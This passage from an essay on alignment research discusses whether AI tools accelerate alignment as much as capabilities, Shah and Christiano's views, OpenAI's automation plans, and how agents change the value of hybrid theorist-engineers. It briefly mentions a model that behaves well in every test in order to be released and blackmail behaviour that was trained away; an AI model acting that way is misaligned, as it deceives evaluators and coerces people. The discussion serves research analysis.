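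AI tools may not speed up alignment research as much as capabilities research. Capabilities researchers can usually tell within weeks whether a change raised a model's scores. Alignment researchers can check a fix just as quickly when the fault shows up in tests, as with the blackmail that Anthropic trained away, but not when a model behaves well in every test in order to be released.

Shah and Christiano therefore disagree less about what AI can do than about which research alignment will need. Shah explicitly addresses his claim to people who think that fixing visible and foreseeable faults can be enough. Christiano considers what would happen if those methods failed. Someone could accept both views and expect AI to help greatly with most alignment research, but not with the part that would matter most if they did fail.

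The Riemann proof is also relevant to Christiano's last worry. Mathematicians could accept the proof before anyone fully understood it because they trusted Lean. Alignment has nothing like Lean for checking the claim that a system is safe, so people would have to judge the arguments themselves, and AI systems could produce those arguments much faster than anyone could read them.

OpenAI plans to automate this work. In September it said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher up to a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and expects that system to work on alignment too. For now, OpenAI's staff set the priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

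### What the predictions mean for hybrids

Faster building can reverse the earlier comparison between hybrids and specialists. In that invented example, a theorist and an engineer each needed 10 days for their half of a project, plus a day to explain things to each other, and a hybrid needed 12 days for each half. Suppose that agents make building five times faster, so that the engineer's half takes 2 days and the hybrid's takes 2.4. The pair would still finish a project every 11 days, because the theorist's work would take as long as before. Two hybrids would finish one every 7.2 days, down from 12.

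The specialists could almost exactly match the hybrids' output per person by changing their ratio of engineers to theorists. One engineer could now serve three theorists, and those four people would complete three projects every 11 days. Hybrids would therefore gain most on teams too small to employ three theorists, or on agendas with only one project at a time.

If taste becomes the scarce skill, a hybrid who is fluent in both theory and code but picks dull problems would be less valuable than a specialist who picks good ones. Agents could also make hybrids less scarce, because a theorist who couldn't build an experiment before can now ask an agent to build it.

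That theorist still has to notice when the agent has built the wrong thing. An agent could easily repeat the earlier engineer's mistake of using implausible test scenarios a hundred thousand times in a morning. The theorist might catch this by reading transcripts, but would be less likely to catch a subtle fault in the code. If MATS is right about senior engineers, the most valuable hybrids will be experienced engineers who have learned to reason about alignment, and there are fewer of those than theorists who have learned some Python.

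If AI takes over much of the theory too, hybrids will write less of both the arguments and the code. Where a computer can check the results, as in much of ARC's work, a team may need only a theorist who can tell whether a formal statement captures the real problem. In evaluation design, someone has to check whether an experiment that one AI system built actually tests an argument that another one wrote, and two specialists could each approve their own half without noticing that it doesn't.
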